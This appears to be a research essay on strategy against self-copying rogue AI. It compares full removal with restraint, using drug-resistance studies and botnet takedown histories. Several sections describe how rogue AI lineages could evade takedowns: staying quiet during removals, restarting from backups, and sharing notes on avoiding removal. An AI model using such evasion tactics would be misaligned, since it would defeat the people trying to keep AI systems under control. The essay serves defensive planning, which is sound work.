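Removing more copies also doesn't increase the number of defenders. Well-fed predators can produce more young, so their population may eventually catch up with an increase in prey. A takedown team grows only if someone pays for more staff, and a successful attack by a rogue AI might persuade funders more than a long list of removals would. With a fixed budget, the pressure on the largest lineage would weaken as copies multiplied.

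Bond and Kamil's results come from experiments in which the jays always had time to inspect the whole moth population. The researchers kept the population at 240 in the first experiment and 200 in the second, and in the second they showed every moth to a jay once a day.

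## Hit hard or hold back? Evidence from antibiotic, malaria and cancer treatment

Unlike predators with their prey, doctors usually try to wipe out an infection or a tumour. For more than a century, most have assumed that killing quickly also gives drug resistance less chance to develop. Some biologists now argue that heavy treatment can help resistant microbes and cancer cells spread. Defenders facing rogue AI would have a similar choice between removing as many copies as they can and deliberately leaving some running.

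A drug-resistant cell corresponds to a rogue AI copy that takedowns rarely reach, perhaps because it sends little traffic or runs on a device that nobody monitors.

### Dead microbes and absent rivals

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, ended his 1945 Nobel lecture by warning about drug resistance and advising, "if you use penicillin, use enough". As Huijben, Bell and colleagues (2013) explain in *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens*, the reasoning is that dead microbes can't evolve. Each time a bacterium divides, it has a small chance of producing resistant offspring, so a drug that quickly stops division gives resistance fewer chances to arise. A high dose can also kill partly resistant microbes that would survive a low one and might later become fully resistant.

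Cancer researchers reached a similar conclusion. *Therapy's Shadow*, a history of research on resistance to chemotherapy, describes a 1964 paper in which Skipper and colleagues held that treatment succeeds only if it kills every cancer cell. It also recounts a 1943 study in which Luria and Delbrück showed that bacteria resistant to a virus had arisen before they encountered it. This finding is a reason to treat early, while the population is still too small to contain a resistant mutant. But once resistant cells exist, killing the others can no longer prevent them from arising.

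Read, Day and Huijben argued in 2011 that heavy dosing could also make resistance worse. Resistant microbes usually stay rare in untreated patients because susceptible ones use up food and provoke the immune system. Heavy dosing removes these rivals and lets the resistant microbes multiply, an effect biologists call competitive release.

### Why a medium dose can be the worst

Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, put both effects into one model. They say that resistance has emerged when resistant microbes become numerous enough to cause symptoms or infect someone else. The probability of this is approximately

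1 − e^(−H), where H = D + S

D is the hazard from mutants that appear during treatment. To calculate it, one multiplies the rate at which resistant mutants appear by π, the chance that a mutant escapes early extinction, and adds up the result over the whole treatment. S is the hazard from resistant microbes that were there at the start. If there were n of them,

S = −n ln(1 − π)

A higher dose kills susceptible microbes sooner, so fewer mutants appear. But it also removes competitors, which raises π. The following example uses invented numbers and keeps π constant during treatment.

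| | Light dose | Heavy dose |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant mutants expected during treatment | 10 | 1 |
| Chance that each one escapes extinction (π) | 1% | 10% |
| Risk of resistance if none were present at the start | 10% | 10% |
| Risk of resistance if five were present at the start | 14% | 47% |

If there are no resistant microbes at the start, the two effects cancel out. If there are five, the heavy dose is much riskier, because preventing mutations does nothing about microbes that are already resistant.

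Competitors keep resistant microbes rare when no drug is used, and an extremely high dose kills even the resistant ones. The risk of resistance is therefore highest somewhere in between, and in Day and Read's models it always had a single peak. Doctors can use only doses that are high enough to work and low enough to be safe. With a single peak, the lowest risk within that range must be at one end, so the best choice is either the smallest effective dose or the largest tolerable one.

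Whether a high or low dose works better can depend on how resistant the strain is. Day and Read simulated 5,000 infections at each dose, first with a resistant strain that the largest safe dose could still suppress. Hitting hard worked best, as it does with modern drug combinations for HIV. When they made the strain resistant enough to grow at any safe dose and changed nothing else, the smallest effective dose worked best. High doses led to fewer outbreaks of the resistant strain, but those outbreaks were very large.

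The hump has good support. Day and Read call it arguably the most robust finding in the experimental literature, and Blanquart (2019), in *Evolutionary epidemiology models to predict the dynamics of antibiotic resistance*, also concludes that in models, the risk is greatest at intermediate doses. But the position of the peak varies widely between drugs and microbes, so a doctor can't choose a dose just from knowing that the hump exists.

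### Rivals that are also parents

Susceptible microbes compete with resistant ones but also produce them by mutation. Colijn and Cohen (2015), in *How competition governs whether moderate or aggressive treatment minimizes antibiotic resistance*, asked which effect matters more. They took a model that earlier researchers had used to defend aggressive treatment and ran it with 60,000 randomly chosen sets of values for growth rates, immune strength, mutation and other factors. For each set, they raised the dose and recorded whether the amount of resistance rose or fell.

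Either moderate or aggressive treatment could work better, and a small change in several values at once could switch which one did. Moderate treatment tended to work better if resistant bacteria were present at the start, grew almost as fast as susceptible ones or faced a weak immune system. Aggressive treatment tended to work better if resistant bacteria were poor competitors and depended on a steady supply of new mutants.

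Colijn and Cohen summarise all this as effective competition, meaning how much resistant bacteria gain, on balance, when susceptible ones decline. They measured it by reducing the susceptible population by 5% in untreated simulations and checking how the resistant population had changed shortly afterwards. When they compared a case where treatment increased resistance with one where it didn't, this measure ranked the two correctly about 94% of the time.

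Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent When Resistance to It Threatens the Patient*, derived a threshold for the choice. They compared killing all susceptible cells with containment, which means using just enough of the drug to keep the total at the highest level the patient can tolerate. Let P be that level, R the number of resistant cells, K the number at which crowding would stop growth, r the growth rate without crowding and ε the fraction of new susceptible cells that turn out resistant. If resistance has no cost, the P − R susceptible cells have two effects on the growth of the resistant population:

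reduction through competition = rR(P − R)/K

addition through mutation = εr(P − R)(1 − P/K)

These are equal when

R = ε(K − P)

Susceptible cells slow resistance down when there are more resistant cells than this number, and speed it up when there are fewer. If the number of resistant cells is already above the threshold when containment begins, containment delays treatment failure longer than killing the susceptible cells would. If it is far below, killing them is usually better. Hansen and colleagues calculate that containment can more than double the time until treatment fails, but can also make a bad prognosis worse.

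### The same dose before and after resistance

Huijben's team tested competitive release in mice infected with a mixture of malaria parasites. In one experiment, the mixture had one resistant parasite for every 100,000 susceptible ones. In the other, which imitated a fresh mutation, the ratio was about one to 100 million. Some mice received no treatment. The others received a full dose of the drug pyrimethamine for five or seven days, a full dose on one day, or half a dose on one day. The analysis covered 61 mice.

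In untreated mice, resistant parasites barely reached detectable numbers. The more drug the mice received, the more resistant parasites they had later. The team used the density of the parasite stage that infects mosquitoes to estimate the chance that resistant parasites would be passed on. The estimated chance was negligible after the lightest treatment and 162 times as high after the most aggressive one. Mice on the lighter treatments were at least as healthy as those on the heaviest.

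Every infection in these experiments included resistant parasites by design, so heavy dosing could not have prevented them from emerging. In *Rapid Response to Selection, Competitive Release and Increased Transmission Potential*, Pollitt, Huijben and colleagues (2014) instead started with susceptible malaria parasites and treated them with another drug, artesunate, using five mice for each dose. At 16, 32 or 64 milligrams per kilogram twice a day, no parasites survived in any of the 15 mice. At 8 milligrams, they came back in three of the five mice. The researchers transferred the survivors to new mice and raised the dose in steps until they had parasites that could survive 64 milligrams.

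They then infected 30 mice with a mixture of partly selected parasites and susceptible ones. A dose of 16 milligrams led to nearly seven times as many resistant parasites in the transmissible stage as a dose of 4 milligrams, and it didn't make the mice any healthier. So a dose that had eliminated the parasites before resistance evolved gave resistant parasites their greatest advantage afterwards. The first experiment used only five mice per dose, so it can't rule out that a rare mutant would occasionally survive.

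The resistant parasites grew as well as ordinary ones in untreated mice, so competitive release doesn't require resistance to reduce fitness. Equally fit parasites still compete for the same blood cells.

### Bacteria held below a limit

*Antibiotics can be used to contain drug-resistant bacteria* (Hansen, Karslake and colleagues, 2020) tested containment with *E. coli* in small glass vials. One vial held only resistant bacteria. Another held the same number of resistant bacteria plus nine times as many susceptible ones, bringing the total to a chosen limit. A computer measured the population in the mixed vial and, whenever it exceeded the limit, added the same dose of antibiotic to both vials, so any difference between them couldn't be due to dosing.

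Resistant bacteria on their own passed the limit in six to nine hours. The mixed vials stayed below it for more than 18 hours in almost every run, even though they had started at the limit. By the end, most of the bacteria in them were resistant, so containment had delayed the takeover but not prevented it.

When the team halved the density limit, the benefit disappeared, and mixed vials exceeded the new limit about as soon as vials with only resistant bacteria. The higher limit was roughly half to two thirds of the density at which growth would have stopped, and the lower limit was a quarter to a third. A moderate number of competing bacteria wasn't enough to hold the resistant ones back.

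Mutation was too rare in these vials to matter, so the experiment couldn't show the harm susceptible bacteria can do by producing resistant mutants. The team also points out that in some infections, such as bacterial meningitis, no number of bacteria is acceptable.

Early results can mislead comparisons of treatments. Pena-Miller, Laehnemann and colleagues (2013), in *When the Most Potent Combination of Antibiotics Selects for the Greatest Bacterial Load*, grew *E. coli* with 16 different mixtures of two antibiotics. On the first day, equal parts of both cut growth by 90%, compared with 50% for either drug alone. After about 30 hours, the best mixture had become the worst, because it had cleared the most space for resistant bacteria. The doses were too low to stop growth completely, so the result applies to strong treatment that still leaves survivors. Defenders could make the same mistake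 if they compared takedown methods by how many copies disappeared on the first day.

### Pausing treatment for prostate cancer

Adaptive therapy applies the idea to people. Doctors stop giving a drug while many susceptible cancer cells are still alive, let the tumour grow back, and then resume. According to *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic*, the first clinical trial began in 2015 at Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. It enrolled men with advanced prostate cancer whose tumours had responded to abiraterone, a drug that blocks the production of testosterone. Each man stopped taking the drug when his level of PSA, a blood protein that indicates how much cancer there is, had fallen by half, and started again when his PSA returned to its original level.

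*Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) reported early results for 11 men, who had used 47% of the standard amount of abiraterone. Scans showed that the cancer had progressed in only one of them. *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) reported fuller results. The median time until the cancer progressed was 33.5 months for 17 men on adaptive therapy, compared with 14.3 months for 16 men who took the drug continuously. Median survival was 58.5 months with adaptive therapy and 31.3 months with continuous treatment. Four men were still going through cycles of treatment after more than four years.

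These differences are large, but the men were not randomly assigned to treatments. The comparison group were eligible patients at the same hospital who had chosen standard treatment. The two groups had similar PSA levels and tumour grades at the start, but they might have differed in other ways that affected their survival.

An earlier trial randomly assigned prostate cancer patients to continuous or intermittent hormone treatment, and after a median follow-up of 9.8 years neither had proved superior. Zhang's team attributes this to the initial eight months of continuous treatment, which in their model killed nearly all the susceptible cells. *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* adds that intermittent treatment followed a fixed schedule, whatever the patient's response. Both explanations are plausible, but the randomised evidence doesn't yet show that pausing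 helps.

Later work hasn't settled the question. *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer* (Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive dosing improved treatment with the drug carboplatin, and suggested using DNA from the blood to track resistant cells in future trials. *Lessons from oncology* (Huijben, Boampong and colleagues, September 2026) still described the clinical evidence that adaptive therapy slows resistance as coming from pilot studies.

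### Would rogue AI lineages hold one another back?

In a forum discussion of agents that copy themselves as text files, one commenter drew on the lesson of antibiotic resistance to argue that defenders shouldn't use an intervention unless they can be reasonably sure it will stop every replicator in a niche. The commenter thought about the worst thing defenders could do was make copying harder until the number of replicators fell, then stop before it reached zero.

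Whether this is good advice depends on how crowded the niche is. Suppose 10,000 copies are running and doubling every three days, and 100 of them are resistant to one kind of takedown. Defenders use that takedown and remove 99% of the susceptible copies, leaving 99 susceptible and 100 resistant. After 17 days there are 10,000 copies again, and half are resistant.

If there are plenty of machines, the takedown hasn't increased the number of resistant copies. They have grown from 100 to about 5,000, as they would have without it. The takedown seems to have backfired because resistant copies now make up a larger share of the population, but without it there would also be nearly 500,000 susceptible copies.

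Now suppose there are only 12,000 suitable machines. Without the takedown, the copies would soon fill them all, and about 120 would be resistant. If the takedown clears the machines first, the surviving copies fill them instead, and about 6,000 are resistant, so the commenter is right to worry in this case.

Day and Read's model leads to the same conclusion. If rivals aren't suppressing resistant copies, removing those rivals doesn't raise π. More removal then reduces the supply of new resistant variants without helping existing ones, so the hump disappears.

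Competition from tolerated copies slows a resistant lineage much only when crowding is severe. If growth slows in proportion to the share of machines already occupied, 10,000 copies on a million suitable machines slow the lineage by 1%, so it doubles every 3.03 days instead of every three. To stretch the doubling time to six days, defenders would have to tolerate half a million copies. Hansen, Woods and Read's threshold marks only where this competition outweighs the new resistant copies that tolerated copies produce. If one new copy in 10,000 is resistant, tolerating 10,000 copies slows resistance once there are more than about 99 resistant copies, but both effects are tiny.

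Small networks could fill up. The worm that Guan and colleagues released reached most of a 33-machine network within a week. The forum commenter expects niches for text-based agents to fill quickly too, because copying takes so few resources. But lineages that run on different kinds of hardware might hardly compete. Colijn and Cohen found that aggressive treatment was more often the better choice when two strains spread independently.

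Lineages could also affect one another through the defenders, much as microbes suppress their rivals by provoking an immune response. A noisy worm might prompt thousands of people to secure their devices, which would also shut out quieter worms that used the same weaknesses. But it might instead keep analysts too busy to look for quiet worms, in which case tolerating it would protect the copies that were hardest to find.

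### Using clumsy replicators as competitors

The commenter thought ineffective replicators might help if they appeared before capable ones. They would probably run scams badly, but might still take most of the cryptocurrency that is easiest to steal and waste it on computing, leaving less for better agents to grow on. People would also gain some experience of dealing with replicators. Another participant agreed there could be some advantages but found the direct harm clearer, and thought there were probably more benign ways to use up those resources.

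Vermeer, writing for the American research organisation RAND in November 2025, considered a deliberate version of this, in which programs would compete with a rogue AI for computing power. Vermeer had doubts about the idea. One reason to share them is that halving a rogue lineage's growth would require the programs to occupy half of the machines it could use. The programs would also slow those machines down for their owners and, if they copied themselves, would need controls of their own.

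Patching a machine also makes it unavailable, but without putting another replicator on it. If defenders patched 500,000 of a million vulnerable machines, they would slow a small lineage about as much as 500,000 competing copies would. A patch is less dependable against a worm that can find another way in, but a competing program could also fail if the worm learned to remove it. Competing programs might therefore be most useful on devices that no one can patch.

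### What restraint would require

Adaptive therapy also relies on resistance being a disadvantage when treatment stops. *Adaptive cancer therapy*, a 2025 article on the method's limits, explains that resistant cells spend resources on defences that are useless without treatment, so susceptible cells can outcompete them during a pause. This kind of disadvantage is common but not universal. Blanquart notes that laboratory studies of bacteria often find one but sometimes don't, perhaps because they miss the part of the life cycle where it matters.

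A rogue AI variant that is hard to notice might copy slightly more slowly as a result, like the quiet fast variant in the earlier three-variant example. If defenders paused takedowns in that example, the noisy fast variant would regain some of its share, but on uncrowded machines the quiet one would keep doubling about every four days. The pause would add noisy copies without removing any quiet ones. An agent that could change its behaviour might avoid the disadvantage altogether by staying quiet during takedowns and copying at full speed between them.

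A larger fitness penalty for resistance can even weaken the case for containment. If the penalty only slows resistant cells' growth, Hansen, Woods and Read's threshold rises, because sensitive cells have less growth to suppress while mutation continues as before. The penalty strengthens the case for containment only if it makes resistant cells more vulnerable to competition.

Defenders would also need to know how many copies were running. Zhang's team could track the whole tumour by measuring PSA every four to six weeks, and the computer in the *E. coli* experiment adjusted the dose as often as every three minutes. No equivalent measure exists for rogue AI, and a count of detected copies would miss the quiet copies that restraint was meant to control.

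Defenders would then have to agree on how many copies to tolerate. A cancer patient who pauses treatment takes the risk himself and may live longer as a result. If defenders left copies running on household devices, the devices' owners would bear the harm so that other people might benefit. Many owners would clean their devices anyway. Huijben, Boampong and colleagues describe a similar conflict with antibiotics, where curing one patient can interfere with preventing the spread of resistance. They contrast this with cancer, in which resistance evolves separately in each patient and doesn't make the drug useless for the next one. Rogue AI would be closer to antibiotics, since a variant that survived one takedown could spread to any other network.

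Harm might not depend much on the number of copies. A thousand bacteria are usually less dangerous than a million, but a single AI agent could break into a hospital's computers or steal something irreplaceable. Tolerated agents would also have more time to learn. If lineages exchanged notes like those small models left for later copies in Anthropic's tests, a tolerated lineage could teach others new ways to avoid removal. Colijn and Cohen's results similarly favoured aggressive treatment across a population of hosts when the rate of acquiring resistance from susceptible strains was high.

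Agents that survived a failed takedown might learn how the defenders found the others, which also gives some support to the commenter's advice against half-measures. This risk is a reason to prepare a takedown carefully and carry it out everywhere at once. It is a weaker reason to do nothing, because undisturbed agents can learn too.

### The case for removing everything early

A young lineage may not contain any resistant variants yet. Suppose a lineage starts with one susceptible copy and doubles every three days, and each new copy has a one-in-10,000 chance of being resistant.

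| Copies running | Days since the first copy | Chance that no resistant variant has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 40 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 50 | less than 0.01% |

A takedown that reached every susceptible copy would have a 90% chance of ending the lineage when it had 1,000 copies, but almost no chance twenty days later. These figures exclude lineages that are already resistant when they escape, because a faster takedown would not prevent that resistance.

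Defenders also have the capacity to remove a small lineage. The team described earlier, which can remove 1,000 copies a day, could clear a lineage that small in a little over a day if it could find every copy. A new lineage usually has plenty of machines to spread to, so removing most of it doesn't free the rest from competition. If the attempt fails, there are no more resistant survivors than there would have been anyway. Restraint could help most late, when machines are full and resistant variants are established, but by then defenders would have to tolerate an enormous population.

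Supporters of adaptive therapy accept much of this reasoning. *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial*, which describes another prostate cancer study, proposes the method for cases that can't be cured. Hansen, Woods and Read say aggressive treatment is obviously right when it reliably eliminates every cell.

Using several methods together could keep complete removal possible for longer. If a variant needed a separate one-in-10,000 change to survive each of two kinds of takedown, a lineage of 100,000 copies would have at most about a 1% chance of having produced a copy that could survive both. Doctors use drug combinations against HIV for the same reason. The benefit would be smaller if one change protected against both methods. For example, if defenders had to notice a copy before they could use either method, a change that made copies harder to notice might protect against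 both.

Variants might also acquire resistance from outside. More than 90% of patients with drug-resistant tuberculosis in Estonia and Cuba caught a strain that was already resistant, according to Huijben, Bell and colleagues. Chloroquine stopped working against malaria in Africa largely because resistant parasites arrived from Asia. An AI lineage could similarly become resistant by switching to a better model or copying another agent's files. Its small size would then be a poor guide to whether defenders could still eliminate it.

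Even a successful removal can't stop new agents from escaping, and it can be hard to tell whether a removal has succeeded. After giving mice the highest dose of artesunate, Pollitt and colleagues injected their blood into fresh mice to check for parasites that a microscope would miss. None of the new mice became infected. Defenders could run a similar check by leaving vulnerable decoy machines online after a takedown, although a cautious agent might recognise and avoid them.

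## What takedowns of botnets and criminal services left behind

Police forces and technology companies have been taking down criminal computer networks for years, often starting with the largest or best known. These operations are the closest real precedent for taking down rogue AI. A botnet is a network of hacked devices that its operators control remotely, so it resembles a lineage of copies, and many botnets descend from the same original code. But botnets have human operators, who can change their name or rewrite their software when the police pursue them.

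### Telling selection from other changes

Suppose a market has 100 criminal services, of which 20 are quiet (hard to notice) and 80 are noisy. Police close 40 of the noisy ones, which raises the quiet share to 33%. Ten of the remaining noisy services then switch to quiet methods, which raises it to 50%. Ten new services then open, all of them quiet, and the share rises to 57%.

Selection accounts for 13 of those 37 percentage points, because only the first step favoured services that were already quiet. The second step was redesign, in which existing operators changed their conduct, and the third was new entry. Someone who knew only the first and last figures could easily attribute the whole change to selection.

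To separate these effects, an investigator has to follow each service and know how noticeable it was before the takedown. Renaming makes this harder. If five of the ten new services were closed ones that had reopened under new names with quieter methods, they would be cases of redesign. Customers or hacked devices can also move to a rival. This relocation changes only how much business each service does, so a count of services would miss it.

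### Two takedowns in 2018

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters are websites that sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, often to people who want to disconnect opponents from online games.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, measured the effects of police action on this market. They used five years of attack records from decoy servers. They also collected the running attack totals that booters display on their websites and checked these for signs of fabrication. They modelled the usual trend and seasonal pattern, then looked for periods when attacks fell well below it.

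In April 2018, police seized the web address of Webstresser, the largest booter at the time. About two weeks later, attacks fell by 21% for three weeks. Several small booters also disappeared, probably because Webstresser had been carrying out attacks for them. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, which the researchers attributed to revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation.

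The FBI went further that December, arresting three operators and seizing 15 web addresses, which immediately put seven booters out of action. Attacks fell by 32% for ten weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) examined the same operation using traffic records from internet providers and also found only a temporary fall. Its estimate of the fall was smaller, possibly because the study period was too short to allow for seasonal changes.

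Before December, three large booters dominated a market that also included many small ones. The operation closed two of the three, and the third ended up with about 60% of the recovering market, so removing most of the largest services produced a more dominant one. Under a rule of targeting the largest service, the survivor would have been next, but the next operation on this scale came four years later.

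The surviving booter was already one of the market leaders, so it hadn't escaped by being small. Collier and colleagues attribute its growth to customers moving from the closed booters. Smaller booters gained less, and a sudden influx of customers could overwhelm them. Attacks began to increase again in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. The main changes in market share therefore seem to have come first from customers switching booters and then from a closed booter reopening.

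The way booters attacked may also have changed. The decoy servers showed attacks levelling off after the takedown, but the booters' own totals kept growing from March, so anyone relying on the decoys alone would have overestimated the takedown's success. From separate research on booter communities, the team believed that the market was moving towards a type of attack that the decoys didn't record. This shift could be selection, if booters already using such attacks gained customers, or redesign, if others switched to them, but the totals can't be used to tell which.

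### The larger operation of 2022 and 2023

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied a much bigger operation in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Working with the police, they ranked booters each week by the number of attacks each booter reported. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized the addresses of 48 large booters, about half of those operating.

Attacks fell in four datasets. The last column adjusts for trend and season, using the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. The first three rows cover the type of attack most closely associated with booters.

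| Source of data | Attacks per week before | Attacks per week after | Fall after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge's decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Alerts from customers of Netscout, a network security company | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

The fall in attacks lasted six weeks at most. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so the takedown may have caused only part of the fall.

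Of the 48 booters, 23 never returned. The other 25 reopened under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours, but the new sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. The number of attacks still recovered. Two major booters, which together reported more than half of all attacks, survived the whole operation and stayed about the same size. The recovery came from new, smaller booters, none of which won a large share. These newcomers replaced much of what the police had removed, as the sceptics of selection would expect.

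It isn't clear why the two leaders survived. Vu and colleagues mention two booters that the FBI left alone in the first round, one because a test attack hadn't worked and the other because its address and servers were outside the United States. If these were the leaders, they survived because of chance and jurisdiction, which have little to do with being hard to notice.

The second round, in May 2023, provides better evidence of selection. Police seized 11 booters, including nine they had already seized in December. All 11 came back, and attacks didn't clearly fall. If each of the nine repeat targets had a 52% chance of returning, as in the first round, the chance of all nine returning would be about 0.3%. The first round had probably driven out the least committed operators and left those most likely to reopen. The researchers similarly suggest that takedowns may push out only weakly committed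 operators.

The nine took a median of one hour to get a site running after registering a new address, compared with eight hours for the booters that reopened in December. Their operators had both survived and gained experience, so the figures can't separate selection from learning. The sample is also too small for a reliable statistical test.

The booter operators' choice of addresses looks more like redesign. In the first round, 88% of the seized addresses were registered in the United States, where the FBI could most easily seize them. In the second, 69% were. Most of the booters were the same in both rounds, so their operators had probably begun registering addresses elsewhere. But the second round included only 13 addresses, so a difference of two or three would explain the drop. The market as a whole may have moved abroad more than these figures show, since addresses beyond the FBI's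 reach were less likely to be in the sample.

Some booters also passed their customers' orders on to bigger ones, so closing one supplier could stop several apparent competitors, as with Webstresser. Ten suppliers received 97% of the automated requests that still reached seized sites.

### Emotet and LockBit

In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of the servers behind Emotet, which Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) called one of the decade's most significant botnets. They also redirected infected machines to police servers, according to The Record's *Global Operation Takes Down Part of Emotet, 'World's Most Dangerous Malware'*. Because the infected machines depended on Emotet's servers for instructions, this was removal by lineage.

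Emotet returned in November 2021 after ten months, a much longer gap than the booter market needed to recover. Taking control of its servers hadn't stopped someone from rebuilding it under the old name, an outcome distinct from both relocation and the survival of a quieter branch. Rivals may well have grown during the gap, but without comparable counts of their infected machines before and after January, it's impossible to tell how much they grew or whether the ones that grew had been less noticeable.

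The ransomware group LockBit made software that locked victims' files until they paid, and rented it to affiliates, who carried out most of the attacks. Police from several countries disrupted the group in February 2024 in Operation Cronos, but Vu and colleagues note that it resurfaced a week later. Its return shows that the name survived, although the business might have been much smaller.

Affiliates could also move to another group. The FBI and other US agencies said in August 2024 that the ransomware group RansomHub, formerly known as Cyclops and Knight, had recently attracted prominent affiliates from LockBit and another large group, ALPHV. A chart of group names would therefore show LockBit being displaced by a new group, even though RansomHub had existed under other names and some of its attackers had come from LockBit.

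Investigators looking for selection here would have to follow affiliates rather than groups, and find out whether those who stayed in business were already harder to notice before the February 2024 takedown or became more careful afterwards. Their records after the takedown could look the same in either case.

### A rival botnet gains

Rapper Bot was a botnet that carried out DDoS attacks for paying customers. In August 2025, US authorities charged its alleged operator and seized its control servers. This freed as many as 95,000 hacked devices for other criminals, according to Law in Action's *Overlords of the Internet*, and a rival botnet called Aisuru took more than a quarter of them.

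This closely matches competitive release. The botnets were competing for the same insecure cameras and routers, and the takedown removed a competitor without securing the devices. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, quotes Netscout engineer Roland Dobbins as saying that even cleaned devices generally get reinfected within minutes of being plugged back in. Vulnerable devices therefore seem to be a crowded niche.

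However, the rival, Aisuru, was just as conspicuous as the botnet that was taken down. In May 2025, three months before the takedown, it launched what was then the largest attack Google's protection service had ever dealt with. The police hadn't yet acted against it. Its gain therefore doesn't support the view that takedowns favour lineages that are harder to notice.

The takedown explains only part of Aisuru's growth. A quarter of 95,000 devices is about 24,000, or 8% of the 300,000 that researchers attributed to Aisuru in September, so most of the rest must have come from elsewhere.

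### Four botnets at once

In March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices. According to US government figures reported by KrebsOnSecurity (2026), Aisuru had issued over 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid at least 90,000, Kimwolf over 25,000 and Mossad roughly 1,000.

By this measure, Aisuru accounted for about 63% of the total and Mossad for 0.3%, so the authorities hadn't simply gone after the largest botnets. Disrupting four competitors together also left fewer established rivals to take over the freed devices, although it couldn't remove every rival. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* describes another botnet, which Nokia researchers had reported the day before. It had infected tens of thousands of Android TV devices and removed competing malware from them.

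That botnet would make a good test case, because it existed before the takedown and was smaller than the main targets. If it grew faster afterward without changing its methods, it would have benefited from the removal of its rivals. But its survival wouldn't necessarily mean it was hard to notice. International police operations take a long time to prepare, so a new botnet might escape one just because it is new.

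The shares also depend on what counts as a separate botnet. Kimwolf began in October 2025 as an offshoot of Aisuru, and Palo Alto Networks, a security company, treats the two as one botnet. Together they issued 71% of the attack commands. The number of commands is a rough measure of a botnet's size, because a single command can involve any number of devices.

### Redesign before the seizure

Police seized the Kimwolf botnet's servers in March 2026 and arrested a suspect in May (Bada, 2026, *Boîtiers Android TV*). In August, CyberScoop reported that Kimwolf was running a new version, with attacks that were harder to tell from ordinary web traffic and a control system that was harder to seize. Anyone comparing the botnet before and after might conclude that the seizure had selected for a less noticeable variant.

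The March seizure cannot have caused the change, because Palo Alto Networks found the new version on 3 February, more than six weeks earlier. The company said that Kimwolf's developers had added a backup means of control in response to takedown efforts in December 2025. This redesign came early enough to prepare Kimwolf for the next attempt.

Selection could still have helped the new version spread. If the March seizure cut off devices running older versions but missed those running the new one, the new version's share would have risen without any further redesign. To find out, researchers would need to know how many devices were running each version just before and after the seizure.

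Botnet operators also copy one another's methods. In January 2026, the security firm Synthient published the weakness that Kimwolf had been using to spread quickly. KrebsOnSecurity reported that this slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but that several other botnets then emerged that copied its way of spreading. The method could therefore become more common even while the botnet that introduced it was slowing down.

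Police pressure has even helped to supply new botnets. Collier and colleagues recount that Mirai's author released the code for the botnet, which was behind record attacks in 2016, soon after the arrest of two booter operators. The author apparently feared arrest too, and wanted an innocent explanation for having a copy. Aisuru uses some of that code, and so does Evooo1Bot, which Poireault (2026), in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies*, described as newly observed in August 2026, ten years after the Mirai attacks.

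### Fewer attacks, but larger ones

Attacks on European organisations fell by 42% in the first half of 2026, according to data from the security company Link11 reported in Woollacott's *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (2026). But the largest attacks reached new highs. In Russia, the March takedown of the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets had not improved the DDoS situation by June, according to CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026).

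The European fall can't be credited to the March operation alone. Nearly half of the period came before it, and police then seized another 53 web addresses linked to booters, according to ThreatCluster's *Global Crackdown on DDoS-for-Hire Services*. The change in the kind of attack is just as hard to interpret, because total counts would look the same under two explanations. Small operators may have given up while powerful ones remained, which would be selection, or the same operators may have switched to fewer, larger attacks.

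Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a summary of the study by Vu's team, says it would be a win if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and became niche services for serious criminals. That makes sense for booters because much of their harm comes from easy access. But with rogue AI, a few very persistent lineages could be more dangerous than many clumsy ones.

### What people lose and copies don't

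These takedowns worked partly by frightening the people who ran the services. After the first seizures in 2022, one booter operator wrote that the income was "risky and unsustainable", and others quietly left. Arresting an operator can also remove skills and contacts that are hard to replace, but deleting a copy of an AI agent removes very little if the same files exist elsewhere.

Booters also need customers who can find them and trust them. The UK's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning that DDoS attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped rising while the advertisements ran, even as attacks on American targets kept growing. The agency later set up fake booters to undermine customers' trust. A rogue AI that sold services to people might be vulnerable to similar tactics, but one that stole its computing power would not depend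 on customers or their trust.

A lineage could also restart from a backup. One saved copy that doubled every three days would become 10,000 copies in 40 days, about as long as the booter market took to recover in 2023. If something was set up to start the saved copy, no operator would have to decide that restarting was worth the risk. Backups could also reverse selection, because an old backup might bring back a noisy variant that defenders had eliminated, along with whatever weakness had let them find it. Lineages that relied on old backups would therefore be harder to wipe out but slower to evolve.

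Seizing control servers would also achieve less against rogue AI than against botnets. A hacked camera may do little harm once nobody can send it orders, so defenders can disable a botnet long before they clean its devices. Vu and colleagues note that millions of machines were still infected years after defenders took over the channels controlling Conficker, a very large botnet. A rogue AI copy with its own model wouldn't need orders, so it would keep working on any device that defenders had failed to clean.

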